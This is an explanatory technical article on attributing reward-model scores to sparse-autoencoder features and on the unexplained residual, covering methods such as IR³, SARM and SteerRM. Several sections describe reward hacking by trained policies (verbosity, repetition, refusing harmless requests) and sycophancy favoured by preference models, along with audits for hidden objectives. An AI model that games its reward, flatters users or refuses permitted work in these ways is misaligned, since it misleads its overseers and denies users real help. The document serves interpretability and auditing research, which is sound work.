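# Unexplained residuals in attributing a reward model's behaviour to identified features

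## Reward models, features and what is left over

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers build reward models because human judgement is slow. They collect a limited number of comparisons from people, fit the reward model to them, and then train a language model, the policy, to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the policy drifts towards whatever earns a high score, researchers want to know what affects the score. They try to divide it among properties they can name, such as accuracy or length, but these rarely account for all of it. The unexplained part is the residual, which is hard to interpret because it can come from a preference nobody intended or simply from an incomplete list of properties.

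### From comparisons to a score

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind the early assistant InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers gave labellers between four and nine answers to one prompt and asked for a ranking. Each ranking breaks up into pairs, six for four answers and thirty-six for nine, and every pair has a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts the two scores into the probability that a person picks $y_c$:

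$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1.5 gives about 0.82. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over the pairs. A pair has a loss of 0.20 if the model ranks it correctly by a margin of 1.5, and 1.70 if the model ranks it incorrectly by the same margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in score, and warns that the formula is useful because it gives a simple loss, but leaves out some of the reasons why preferences vary.

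The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons cannot fix the level of the scores. Any amount $f(x)$ added to the score of every answer to a prompt $x$ cancels out. A score of 4 for a recipe and 2 for a piece of legal advice therefore does not make the recipe the better answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by such an $f(x)$ also have the same optimal policy under the usual constrained form of training. OpenAI's team chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstration answers averaged 0.

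An analyst who tries to explain raw scores across many prompts may thus spend much of the effort on offsets that affect no preference, and may report a large residual made up mostly of these offsets. Explaining the gap in score between two answers to the same prompt is safer, though the scale of these gaps differs between models. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured average gaps between preferred and dispreferred answers of 4.5 to 9.4 units in one open reward model, Skywork-Reward, and of 0.02 to 0.10 in another, ArmoRM. A residual of half a unit would be small for Skywork-Reward but at least five times the average gap for ArmoRM.

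The score itself comes from the network's last layer. A reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model, which ends in a layer that rates every word in the vocabulary as a possible next word. Developers replace that layer with a reward head, a linear layer with a single output. In the default design that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the head reads the activation vector (the list of numbers that represents the text inside the network) at the last token of the answer. In symbols,

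$$r(x,y) = w_r^{\top} h(x,y) + b_r$$

where $h$ is that final vector, $w_r$ a fixed set of weights and $b_r$ a constant. In Skywork-Reward, $h$ has 4,096 entries, so the score is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers. There is nothing obscure about the sum. The difficulty is that a single entry of $h$ seldom corresponds to anything a person could describe.

### Features, and one score divided

A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to a describable property of the text. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, its dictionary. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, used a dictionary of 65,536 features, sixteen times the 4,096 numbers in the vector, with at most 192 active at once. Their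 SAE computes how strongly each feature responds, sets all but the strongest responses to zero, multiplies each remaining response by its feature's direction, and adds the results to form a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. A language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "ethical considerations". Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, caution that a short description will rarely capture everything a feature responds to.

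Attribution assigns parts of the score to features. If the reward head is linear, splitting the vector into a sum also splits the score into a sum.

Take an invented case. A user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for confirmation. Answer A agrees, at length. Answer B replies in one line that it is not. The reward model gives A 3.4 and B 1.9, a lead of 1.5 for the wrong answer. The analyst has three channels, a channel being any feature, model component or named trait that receives part of the score: length, agreement with the user, and correctness. Suppose length contributes 0.9 to A's lead, agreement 1.1, and correctness −1.2. Then

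$$1.5 = 0.9 + 1.1 - 1.2 + 0.7$$

and the last term, 0.7, is the residual: the total minus what the channels explain. (The word has no connection with the "residual stream", the engineers' name for the running activation vector inside a transformer.) A's confident tone might account for the 0.7, or its headings, or something stranger. A residual of zero would not have settled the matter either, since a bonus for tone and an equal penalty for formatting would cancel and leave no trace in this pair.

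### What the residual depends on

The size of a residual depends first on the channels among which the score is divided. Nadaf splits the score of a 32-layer reward model among the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks, the two kinds of unit that make up each layer, plus the initial embedding of the text. This split is exact, so the residual is zero for every answer. But "the MLP in layer 31" is not a property of a text, so the split doesn't explain what the model rewards. SAE features are more readable channels, but dividing the score among them leaves a remainder. Zhang and colleagues avoid the remainder by building a reward model that computes its score directly from the SAE's features. However, they could describe only part of the SAE's dictionary, because some features almost never activate and the texts they searched were limited.

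An attribution also depends on the audit distribution, the set of prompts and answers on which the analyst computes and checks it. Movva and colleagues describe an extreme case in which both answers in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, so the data cannot measure any preference between the two. A reward model could hold a strong one, and neither the explained part nor the residual would show it. In less extreme cases, a channel's explained variance, the share of the variation in reward that it reproduces, can still differ widely between datasets. In the reinforcement-learning environments of *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), one judge's harmfulness score reproduced 65 per cent of the variance in reward in one environment and 5 per cent in another. A figure for explained variance therefore means little unless the reader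 knows which data it was computed on.

The unexplained share also depends on the baseline used to measure fit. Movva and colleagues trained SAEs on the differences between answers in seven preference datasets and used the resulting features, about four active per pair, to predict which answer people chose. The features recovered 84 per cent of the improvement over chance achieved by a predictor with access to the full text embeddings from which they came, and 67 per cent of that achieved by a reward model fine-tuned on the same choices. The unexplained share is therefore about a sixth with the first baseline and a third with the second.

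The residual can almost vanish when it is measured by accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 traits, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression to the human choices. The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, compared with roughly 72 per cent for a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters. However, two predictors with the same accuracy can be wrong about different pairs, and accuracy reflects only which answer a predictor favours, not by how much.

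### Three residuals

Attribution methods differ in what they try to reproduce, and so in what they leave unexplained. An SAE leaves a reconstruction error, the vector $h - \hat{h}$. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies this error itself, though in ordinary language models rather than reward models. The error has no value in units of reward until the reward head acts on it, and a small error along $w_r$ can change the score more than a large error in another direction. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains its SAE to reduce errors in both the vector and the score. The reward residual is the part of the score that the chosen channels do not account for.

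Experiments that intervene on the model leave a mediation residual, the part of a causal effect that does not pass through the chosen intermediate variables. A researcher can delete a feature, or use patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input, and measure how much the score changes. Logan Riggs did this with a preference model of about seven billion parameters in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. Answers that conceded that the user was right and the assistant wrong received much higher scores. Removing three features that responded to such phrases reversed only part of this gain, so some of the effect reached the score by another route.

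Researchers can also regress a reward model's scores on traits described in plain English, without examining the model's internals. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) have a language model rate each answer between 0 and 1 on every trait. They then combine the ratings into a predicted reward, square its difference from the actual reward, and average the result over prompts and successive checkpoints of the policy during training. The part the regression leaves unexplained is again a reward residual, but averaged over a dataset.

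The three residuals can't be converted into one another. A perfect SAE would have no reconstruction error, but a regression on the names of its features could still fit badly if the names were poor. Traits can also predict a score well because they correlate with its real cause, and intervening on those traits would then leave most of the effect in place.

### Hidden objective or unfinished list

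A large residual may reflect a hidden objective, meaning a systematic preference that the developers did not intend and that the stated channels do not reveal. It may instead reflect an incomplete dictionary that lacks a feature for something mundane, such as punctuation. Riggs's preference model shows how these explanations can overlap. It gave lower scores to answers that contained web addresses, and removing the five strongest URL features did not close the gap. Nobody had set out to penalise URLs, but the preference had a mundane source in the training data. A commenter on the post counted 940 training pairs in which "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer and 199 in which it appeared only in the preferred one. The SAE had split the preference across several features, including one for the slashes and another for ".com", so the gap that remained after removing five was probably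 due to other URL features. For most models no such count is available to settle the question, which is one reason some researchers plant an objective in a model and test whether their tools recover it.

Noise may also explain part of the residual. The labellers who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so no list of traits can fully predict individual human choices. A reward model, however, returns essentially the same score each time it reads the same text, so disagreement among labellers cannot by itself explain why an analyst fails to reproduce that score. Noise can still contribute, because the model may have learned chance patterns in its training labels, and the judge that rates answers for "agreement" or "correctness" makes errors.

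Channels can also interact. Suppose a reward model adds one point only when an answer is both long and in agreement with the user, and that the four combinations of long or short, agreeing or disagreeing, are equally common. The best additive fit has an intercept of −0.25 and adds half a point for each property. Its predictions are off by 0.25 for every combination, and it leaves a third of the variance unexplained, even though both properties are on the list. Similar interactions occur in preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three datasets and finds that the reward for agreement changes in size, and even in sign, with the validity of the user's claim, the user's openness, the subject and the annotation protocol. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. An analyst who gives agreement one fixed weight, as in the example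 of the Great Wall, would leave all of that variation in the residual and might mistake it for something hidden.

### In the reward model or in the policy

An unintended preference in a reward model affects how it scores answers, but a policy trained against that model may not acquire a matching objective. Sharma and colleagues had evidence on both for Claude 2, an assistant from Anthropic. Its preference model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a user's misconception above a bare correction in 95 per cent of cases, but this bias alone predicted the policy's behaviour poorly. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one the preference model scored highest, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. Some forms of sycophancy did rise during reinforcement learning, but the policy had already shown sycophancy before that stage, which suggests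 that earlier training was part of the cause.

Beigi and colleagues start from the policy. They compare its answers with those of the model before RLHF, fit a new reward function that would account for the change, and decompose that function with an SAE. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the originals at 0.89 or better. They accept that many reward functions can yield the same policy, so a residual in their method concerns a reconstruction of what the policy learned. That reconstruction could omit a quirk of the original reward model that the policy never exploited.

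Knowing every score on an audit distribution is not enough to predict what training will do. A theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes four cases with the same reward functions and audit data, and so the same value on any benchmark computed from them. The cases differ only in the reference policy, from which optimisation starts, and that difference is enough to reverse the sign of the effect on the trained policy.

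## The part of the score that a sparse autoencoder misses

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an activation vector perfectly. At the last layer of a reward model, the part it fails to rebuild is worth a definite number of reward points. Write the final activation vector as

$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + e$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$'s response, $d_i$ its direction, $b$ a constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, and $e$ the reconstruction error. The reward head, with weights $w$ and constant $c$, computes $r = w \cdot h + c$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

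$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + (w \cdot b + c) + w \cdot e$$

Feature $i$ contributes $f_i(w \cdot d_i)$ to the score, the bracket is the same for every answer, and the last term, $w \cdot e$, is the reward residual. The decomposition is exact. Because $w \cdot d_i$ depends only on the weights of the two networks, an analyst can calculate how much the score changes per unit of each feature's response without running the model on any text.

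For two answers to the same prompt the bracket cancels:

$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i (f_i^A - f_i^B)(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (e_A - e_B)$$

An error that both answers share therefore does no harm to the comparison. Two small errors with opposite effects on the score add up.

### A small error can hold the whole score

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how much of the activation it reproduces. This measure does not depend on $w$, so choosing an SAE on reconstruction alone can mean choosing one that explains none of the score. Suppose the activation is $h = (10, 1)$ and the head has $w = (0, 5)$ and $c = 0$. The score is 5, and all of it comes from the second entry. If one SAE returns $(10, 0)$, its error is $(0, 1)$, with a squared length of 1 out of a total of 101. It misses only about 1 per cent of the activation by this measure, but its reconstruction gives a score of 0. If another SAE returns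 $(5, 1)$, its error is $(5, 0)$, with a squared length of 25. That is about 25 per cent of the total, but the reconstruction still gives the full score of 5.

Real activations can be almost as lopsided as those in the toy example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few very large activations put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can then explain 99.96 per cent of the total variance while leaving 33 per cent of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards reduced the error in the remaining content by up to 33.9 per cent. They did not test reward models, but a reward head that reads mainly from the other directions would have the same problem as in the toy example.

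The share of activation variance that an SAE explains does not determine how much of the variation in reward it misses. An SAE with 90 per cent of variance explained would miss about 10 per cent of the variation in reward if activations and errors were both spread evenly over all directions. But training has pointed $w$ at whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones. An SAE may reproduce those directions unusually well, if they matter in most kinds of text, or unusually badly, if they account for little of the total variance.

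### Where the sum stops being exact

The derivation assumes that the head reads $h$ directly. In most current reward models a normalisation layer sits in between and rescales the vector to a standard size. In its simplest form it divides $h$ by the root mean square of its entries, $s(h)$, so that

$$r = \frac{w \cdot h}{s(h)} + c$$

The score is divided by $s(h)$, which depends on every entry of $h$, so a feature to which $w$ gives no weight can still change the score. In the toy example, $s(10,1)$ is about 7.1 and the score becomes 0.70. For the reconstruction $(5,1)$, the divisor is 3.6 and the score is 1.39. The reconstruction's score is now nearly double the original's, although the two were equal before the division.

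Training the SAE on the vector after normalisation makes the sum exact again. Alternatively, the analyst can hold $s(h)$ at its actual value for each answer. The contributions then add up, but the score added per unit of a feature's activation varies from answer to answer, and the constant $w \cdot b$ no longer cancels between two answers. A feature's contribution also no longer equals the change in score from deleting it. Nadaf treats the normalisation as absorbed into $w$ in the analysis but leaves it in place when the model computes real scores, and calls the mismatch "the price of a tractable linear story". The split of the score among attention and MLP blocks in *reward-lens* depends on the same convention.

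The expression $w \cdot e$ no longer applies when the SAE is at an earlier layer, because the remaining attention and MLP blocks are not linear. Attention also carries information from all the other tokens to the last one, so reconstruction errors at every position affect the score. To find the reward residual, the analyst has to replace $h$ with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and subtract the new score from the old one.

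Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, ran this test on reward models built from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original Llama. At layers 0 to 9, the replacement moved the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. Above layer 9, the shifts became erratic and the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude. Sun and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, which they think changed the upper layers most. If so, part of this residual comes from using SAEs trained on a different model.

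Nadaf found that Skywork-Reward's scores for preferred and dispreferred answers differed by 4.5 to 9.4 points on average, so a shift of about one point would be somewhere between 7 and 25 per cent of the gap. But these are shifts in individual scores. Their effect on the gap mostly cancels if both scores in a pair move in the same direction, and doubles if they move in opposite directions.

Some evidence suggests that much of it cancels out. Sun and colleagues wanted to stop reward models from favouring answers in Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold type. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference. They then set those features to zero and passed the edited reconstruction to the next layer. On benchmark pairs where the wrong answer had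 the better formatting, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six models. On pairs with identical formatting, it fell by about one point. Passing on only the reconstruction discards the error, so in these early layers the error seldom decided which answer scored higher.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that reverse their preference when someone paraphrases the answers or appends a stock phrase such as a safety warning. Its sparse autoencoders were trained on the reward models' own activations at layer 12. One proposed repair suppresses the features that the altered text overactivates and replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction. With this repair, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 87.0 per cent to between 80.4 and 81.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and from 83.0 to between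 57.9 and 59.8 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The other repair leaves the activation unchanged and adds a learned correction to the original score, which kept accuracy within about 1.5 percentage points of its starting value.

The first repair both suppresses features and discards the reconstruction error, so either could cause the loss of accuracy. The discarded error is the likelier cause, because each model's loss was nearly the same in all four runs. Each run targeted a different combination of dataset and alteration, but all four replaced the activation with its reconstruction. The SAEs were also trained on a single dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, while RewardBench 2 includes mathematics and precise instructions. An SAE that reconstructs the first kind of text well may lose much more of the second.

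### Features without a total

None of these experiments shows how much of the variation in scores SAE features explain. The early work had other aims. In 2024, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* described SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six layers of a preference model. From roughly 155,000 pairs of answers, Riggs selected the 2,000 with the largest gaps in score. Riggs used a gradient approximation to estimate every feature's effect on the reward, then deleted the 300 most promising features one at a time to measure their actual effects.

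This procedure was good at finding individual causes. For example, deleting a feature for the phrase "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. It was less good at explaining the whole gap in reward between two answers. The model penalised repetitive answers, and deleting two features, one for the repetition and one for the punctuation after it, removed much of the penalty, but deleting the next few did not remove the rest. An exchange of "Thank you" and "No problem!" raised the score of almost any answer, and deleting the four features that responded to it usually left some of the bonus. Riggs wrote that the features did not explain all of the differences in reward, but gave no overall figure. Such a figure would not have applied to ordinary pairs, because the pairs were chosen for their extreme gaps.

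In that work, the SAEs on later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed their activations less well. Riggs suggested that late activations in a reward model may not be sums of a few features at all. But the exact formula for the residual holds only at the last layer. If SAEs work worst there, an analyst who wants a better dictionary has to use an earlier layer and give up the exact formula.

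In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) placed an SAE three quarters of the way through the layers of small reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 pairs of answers concerning safety. They ranked its 16,384 features by how differently each responded to chosen and rejected answers, and had GPT-4o pick out those related to safety, which left 32. To test the selection, they reversed the labels on the 5 per cent of training pairs in which these features differed most, and trained the reward model again. Its accuracy fell from 94.9 to 75.1 per cent on safety questions but hardly changed on ordinary chat. Reversing a random 5 per cent lowered safety accuracy by about one point.

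The features clearly identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, but they do not divide up its score, because the ranking does not measure how each feature affects the reward. A feature could respond very differently to the two answers in a pair without affecting the score. Li and colleagues therefore have no sum of contributions to subtract from the score, and so no residual in the sense used here.

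Nadaf had the necessary formula in software by April 2026, but listed the measurement as the next experiment to run. The question was whether the few features with the largest contributions would account for most of the variance in reward on new answers. An appendix to *reward-lens* says that even the full dictionary leaves "a small fraction" of the variance unexplained, with no number attached. No one appears to have published the number since, and the shifts of 0.65 to 1.14 points in *SteerRM* are the nearest thing to it. For pairs of answers, the quantity would be

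$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big[w \cdot (e_A - e_B)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}\big[r_A - r_B\big]}$$

Training the SAE takes the most computation, which Nadaf puts at 8 to 24 hours per layer on one high-end graphics processor. After that, the calculation takes one pass of the reward model over each answer and a few multiplications. It is strange that papers routinely report reconstruction error but leave out a figure that takes so little extra work to compute.

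### Training the autoencoder to care about the reward

An ordinary SAE has no reason to avoid errors along $w$. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* ended with a suggestion to train on differences in reward as well as on reconstruction, and Beigi and colleagues later used a loss of this kind:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(w \cdot h - w \cdot \hat{h})^2$$

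The second term is $\lambda$ times the square of the reward residual. In the toy example, the reconstruction $(10, 0)$ has a loss of $1 + 25\lambda$ and the reconstruction $(5, 1)$ has a loss of 25. Training therefore favours the first reconstruction at $\lambda = 0$ and switches to the second once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.96.

Reducing the residual this way leaves fewer features to represent the rest of the activation, because a dictionary has a limited number of them. If $\lambda$ is very large, the SAE may also learn a feature that points along $w$ and simply tracks the score. The residual would then be close to zero, but the feature would not explain why an answer scored highly. The analyst therefore has to check that a reward-aware SAE's features respond to something in the text that a person can recognise without looking at the score.

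The reward can also enter through the training data, which may introduce a confound. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and Jameson, 2026) describes an SAE trained on an ordinary language model's activations from both high-reward and low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. A small set of its features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. These features may reflect whether an attempt was complete rather than how good its reasoning was, because 99 per cent of the high-reward attempts contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only the attempt's length, whether it contained a box and whether its reasoning section had been closed could also tell the groups apart fairly well.

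Nagilla and colleagues concluded that their features mostly tracked whether the model had finished its solution. An SAE trained without the reward showed no separation at all. A dictionary fitted to the reward can therefore explain it through a surface property that merely correlates with it in the data. This is a serious flaw unless the reward model itself relies on that property.

### IR³ and its two residuals

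The framework in which Beigi and colleagues use their reward-aware SAE, IR³, is meant for an auditor who can sample answers from a trained policy but has no access to the reward model behind it. The auditor also needs the version of the policy from before RLHF. The starting point is a standard result about the constrained form of RLHF, in which a penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the trained policy $\pi_E$ close to the original policy $\pi_0$:

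$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to the exponential of its reward, and $Z(x)$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. The change in an answer's probability therefore determines its reward, up to the scale $\beta$ and an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Beigi and colleagues instead take one answer from the trained policy and four from the original policy for each prompt, and train a network of 98 million parameters to give the trained policy's answer the highest score. Both $Z(x)$ and the original probabilities cancel out of the calculation. After about 50,000 comparisons, the network's score serves as the recovered reward.

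To test the recovery, the researchers trained policies on five known reward models and compared the recovered rewards with the real ones. The rank correlations ran from 0.81 for ArmoRM to 0.89 for UltraRM, so only the best case reaches the "0.89 or better" given in the paper's introduction. The Pearson correlations were 0.86 to 0.91, so a straight-line fit leaves 17 to 26 per cent of the variance in the real reward unexplained. Some of that variance may come from offsets between prompts, which the method cannot recover and which do not affect preferences. Pairwise comparisons are a fairer test, and in 12 to 16 per cent of them the two rewards ranked the answers differently.

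These disagreements had little effect on training. New policies trained on the recovered rewards won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons with policies trained on the real rewards, and 50 per cent would mean that a judge could find no difference in quality. This is reassuring for an auditor who wants to know what shaped the policy, but not for one looking for quirks of the reward model that the policy never exploited.

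The SAE comes next. It decomposes the last activation vector of the recovered reward network, and the result is what Beigi and colleagues call a scorecard:

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + \text{constant}, \qquad \omega_i = w \cdot d_i$$

This is the decomposition from the start of the section with the term $w \cdot e$ left out. Between the real reward $R^*$ and the scorecard there are now two gaps:

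$$R^* - \hat{R} = \underbrace{(R^* - R_\theta)}_{\text{recovering the reward}} + \underbrace{(R_\theta - \hat{R})}_{\text{the SAE's } w \cdot e}$$

where $R_\theta$ is the recovered reward, on the same scale and with the same zero point as the original. In the example of the Great Wall, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 1.5. Suppose that the recovered reward prefers it by 1.2 and the scorecard by 1.4. The first step has lost 0.3 and the second has put back 0.2, for reasons that have nothing to do with each other. The scorecard looks 93 per cent complete, and two errors have hidden one another. Beigi and colleagues measured the first gap thoroughly. For the second they give no figure, nor do they report the size of the dictionary or the value of $\lambda$, so the total is unknown even on their own test cases.

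The scorecard is used to detect reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through a shortcut without giving better answers. An auditor supplies between 100 and 500 examples of a known kind of hacking. For each feature, the method averages the contribution $\omega_i f_i$ over these examples and compares it with the feature's usual contribution. A feature counts as a hacking feature if it adds to the reward and its average contribution is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For policies that had learned to write at excessive length, the method found 22 hacking features, including eight for verbose elaboration, six for repeating earlier parts of the answer and five for unnecessary caveats. For policies that refused harmless requests, it found 19, mostly for stock refusal phrases and hedging.

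The combined contribution of these features was then used to sort new answers into hacked and honest ones. The chance that a hacked answer ranked above an honest one was 0.91 in a synthetic test of over-optimisation, 0.88 for excessive length and 0.86 for excessive caution. Ranking by the original reward gave 0.68 to 0.72. A simple rule designed for each case gave 0.58 to 0.79, with the best result on length, which is easy to count. The abstract also gives a precision above 90 per cent, but the areas under the precision-recall curve in the detailed results are only 0.78 to 0.84.

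The method performed well on kinds of hacking that somebody had already recognised, but, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, its need for labelled examples limits it on kinds no one has anticipated. The residual limits it further, because the method divides the scorecard into a clean part and a hacking part, and $w \cdot e$ belongs to neither. If a shortcut has no feature in the dictionary, the method cannot flag it, however many labelled examples it has. Developers who then retrain the policy on the clean part alone also lose any legitimate preferences the residual contained.

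### A reward model with nothing left over

Zhang and colleagues remove the residual by changing the model. They first train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama model, using only the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text, on the theory that these tokens summarise what came before. They then discard every layer above the SAE, along with the decoder that would have rebuilt the activation. A new reward head reads the feature responses directly:

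$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the response of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its learned weight. The head and the layers below it are trained on 80,000 preference pairs while the encoder stays frozen. The model, SARM, never reconstructs an activation, so there is no reconstruction error $e$ and the reward residual is zero for every answer.

Although the head can use only features in the dictionary, the largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of the 71.8 of a Skywork model with 7.5 billion. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size reduced the score to 68.4, so the learned features contribute something. The SAE's position in the model mattered much more than its size. In a smaller version with 28 layers, moving the SAE from layer 14 to layer 7 cut the score from 62.5 to 36.2, whereas dictionaries from half to twice the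 standard width all scored between 62 and 64.

SARM does well on benchmarks because the layers below the SAE continue to learn, so training can rearrange the activations until the fixed features carry the information the head uses. For the same reason, SARM cannot stand in for an existing reward model. Its scorecard is a complete account of SARM, but a developer who has already trained a policy on another reward model would need to know how closely the two models agree on each answer. The difference between their scores is again a residual. Zhang and colleagues compare only SARM's accuracy with that of other reward models and do not measure this difference.

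The objection is weaker for a developer who has not yet trained a policy, because they can use SARM itself as the reward model and correct it by hand. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a single feature related to safety, the scores of safe answers to dangerous questions rose, while those of other answers hardly changed.

Any such correction depends on knowing what the feature responds to. One of SARM's features, which GPT-4o labelled "ethical considerations", has a positive weight in the reward head. The passages that activate it include a warning against asking for sensitive information by email and the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The features' contributions add up to the whole score, but an analyst who relied on the label would attribute points to ethics that the answer earned by ending politely.

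## What reconstruction error is made of

At the last layer, the reward residual is what the reward head computes from the reconstruction error, so explaining the residual means finding out what the error contains. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary language models, and preference training may change what an SAE misses. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests on a reward model, so the findings are still only hypotheses about such models.

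### Predicting the error

Engels and colleagues found that a linear formula can predict much of the reconstruction error from the activation, so that part of the error is not noise. They took published SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3.1, ran the language models on 300 long passages, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted regressions to 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

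One regression predicted only the squared length of the error, $\lVert e \rVert^2$, from the activation $h$, and accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of its variation between tokens. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the number of active features, did worse. The fit was weaker in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few, which is a problem for studying reward models because their heads take their input from the last layer.

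A linear function can give a vector's squared length if the vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength. It cannot do so for vectors in general, because doubling a vector quadruples its squared length. Suppose the error consists of two such features with strengths 2 and 3. Its squared length is 0, 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present. Twice the amount of the first feature plus three times the amount of the second gives the same four numbers. Real features vary in strength and are only nearly perpendicular, so the fit is looser, but one would still expect a good fit if the error held many rarely active features that the SAE had not learned.

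The other regression predicts the whole error vector and splits it in two:

$$e = \underbrace{Bh}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bh)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Here $B$ is the best-fitting matrix, and the regression's constant is left out. The regression accounted for between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error. This share was lower in SAEs with wider dictionaries or more active features.

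If an SAE has no feature for some direction, the error contains whatever the activation has along that direction, and $B$ can reproduce it. Other errors are harder to reproduce. Suppose a feature responds only above a threshold of 0.5. The SAE then misses the feature entirely at a strength of 0.4 but can reconstruct it exactly at a strength of 2. The error is 0.4 in the first case and 0 in the second, and no straight line through zero fits both.

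$B$ was predicting more than shrinkage, though the Gemma reconstructions were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. If $B$ had only restored the lost length, $Bh$ would point the same way as $h$ and the cosine of the angle between them would be 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

### Missing features, dense content and the SAE's own mistakes

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of true features plus some content $D(h)$ that no small set of directions can represent. If the SAE has learned the $m$ most common features, and learned them imperfectly, its error has three sources:

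$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} a_i u_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{D(h)}_{\text{dense content}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} (a_i u_i - \hat a_i \hat u_i)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}}$$

where $u_i$ and $a_i$ are the direction and strength of a true feature, and $\hat u_i$ and $\hat a_i$ are the SAE's versions of them.

SAEs certainly miss some features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

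Engels and colleagues argue that the linear error is mostly missing features and dense content, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE. They tested this on data whose composition they knew. They treated SAE reconstructions as activations, passed them through the SAE again, and removed some features from the dictionary. They then added noise either to the input, to imitate dense content, or to the output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates correlated closely with both kinds of noise, at 0.98 for dense content and 0.90 for introduced error. When they built the data from random vectors instead, the method failed even without added noise. The estimates therefore depend on the features being arranged as they are in an SAE's dictionary, and nobody knows whether a reward model's features are arranged that way.

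Engels and colleagues found that the squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than the squared length of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a single Gemma SAE, for which the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the one trained on the nonlinear error. The features learned from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability.

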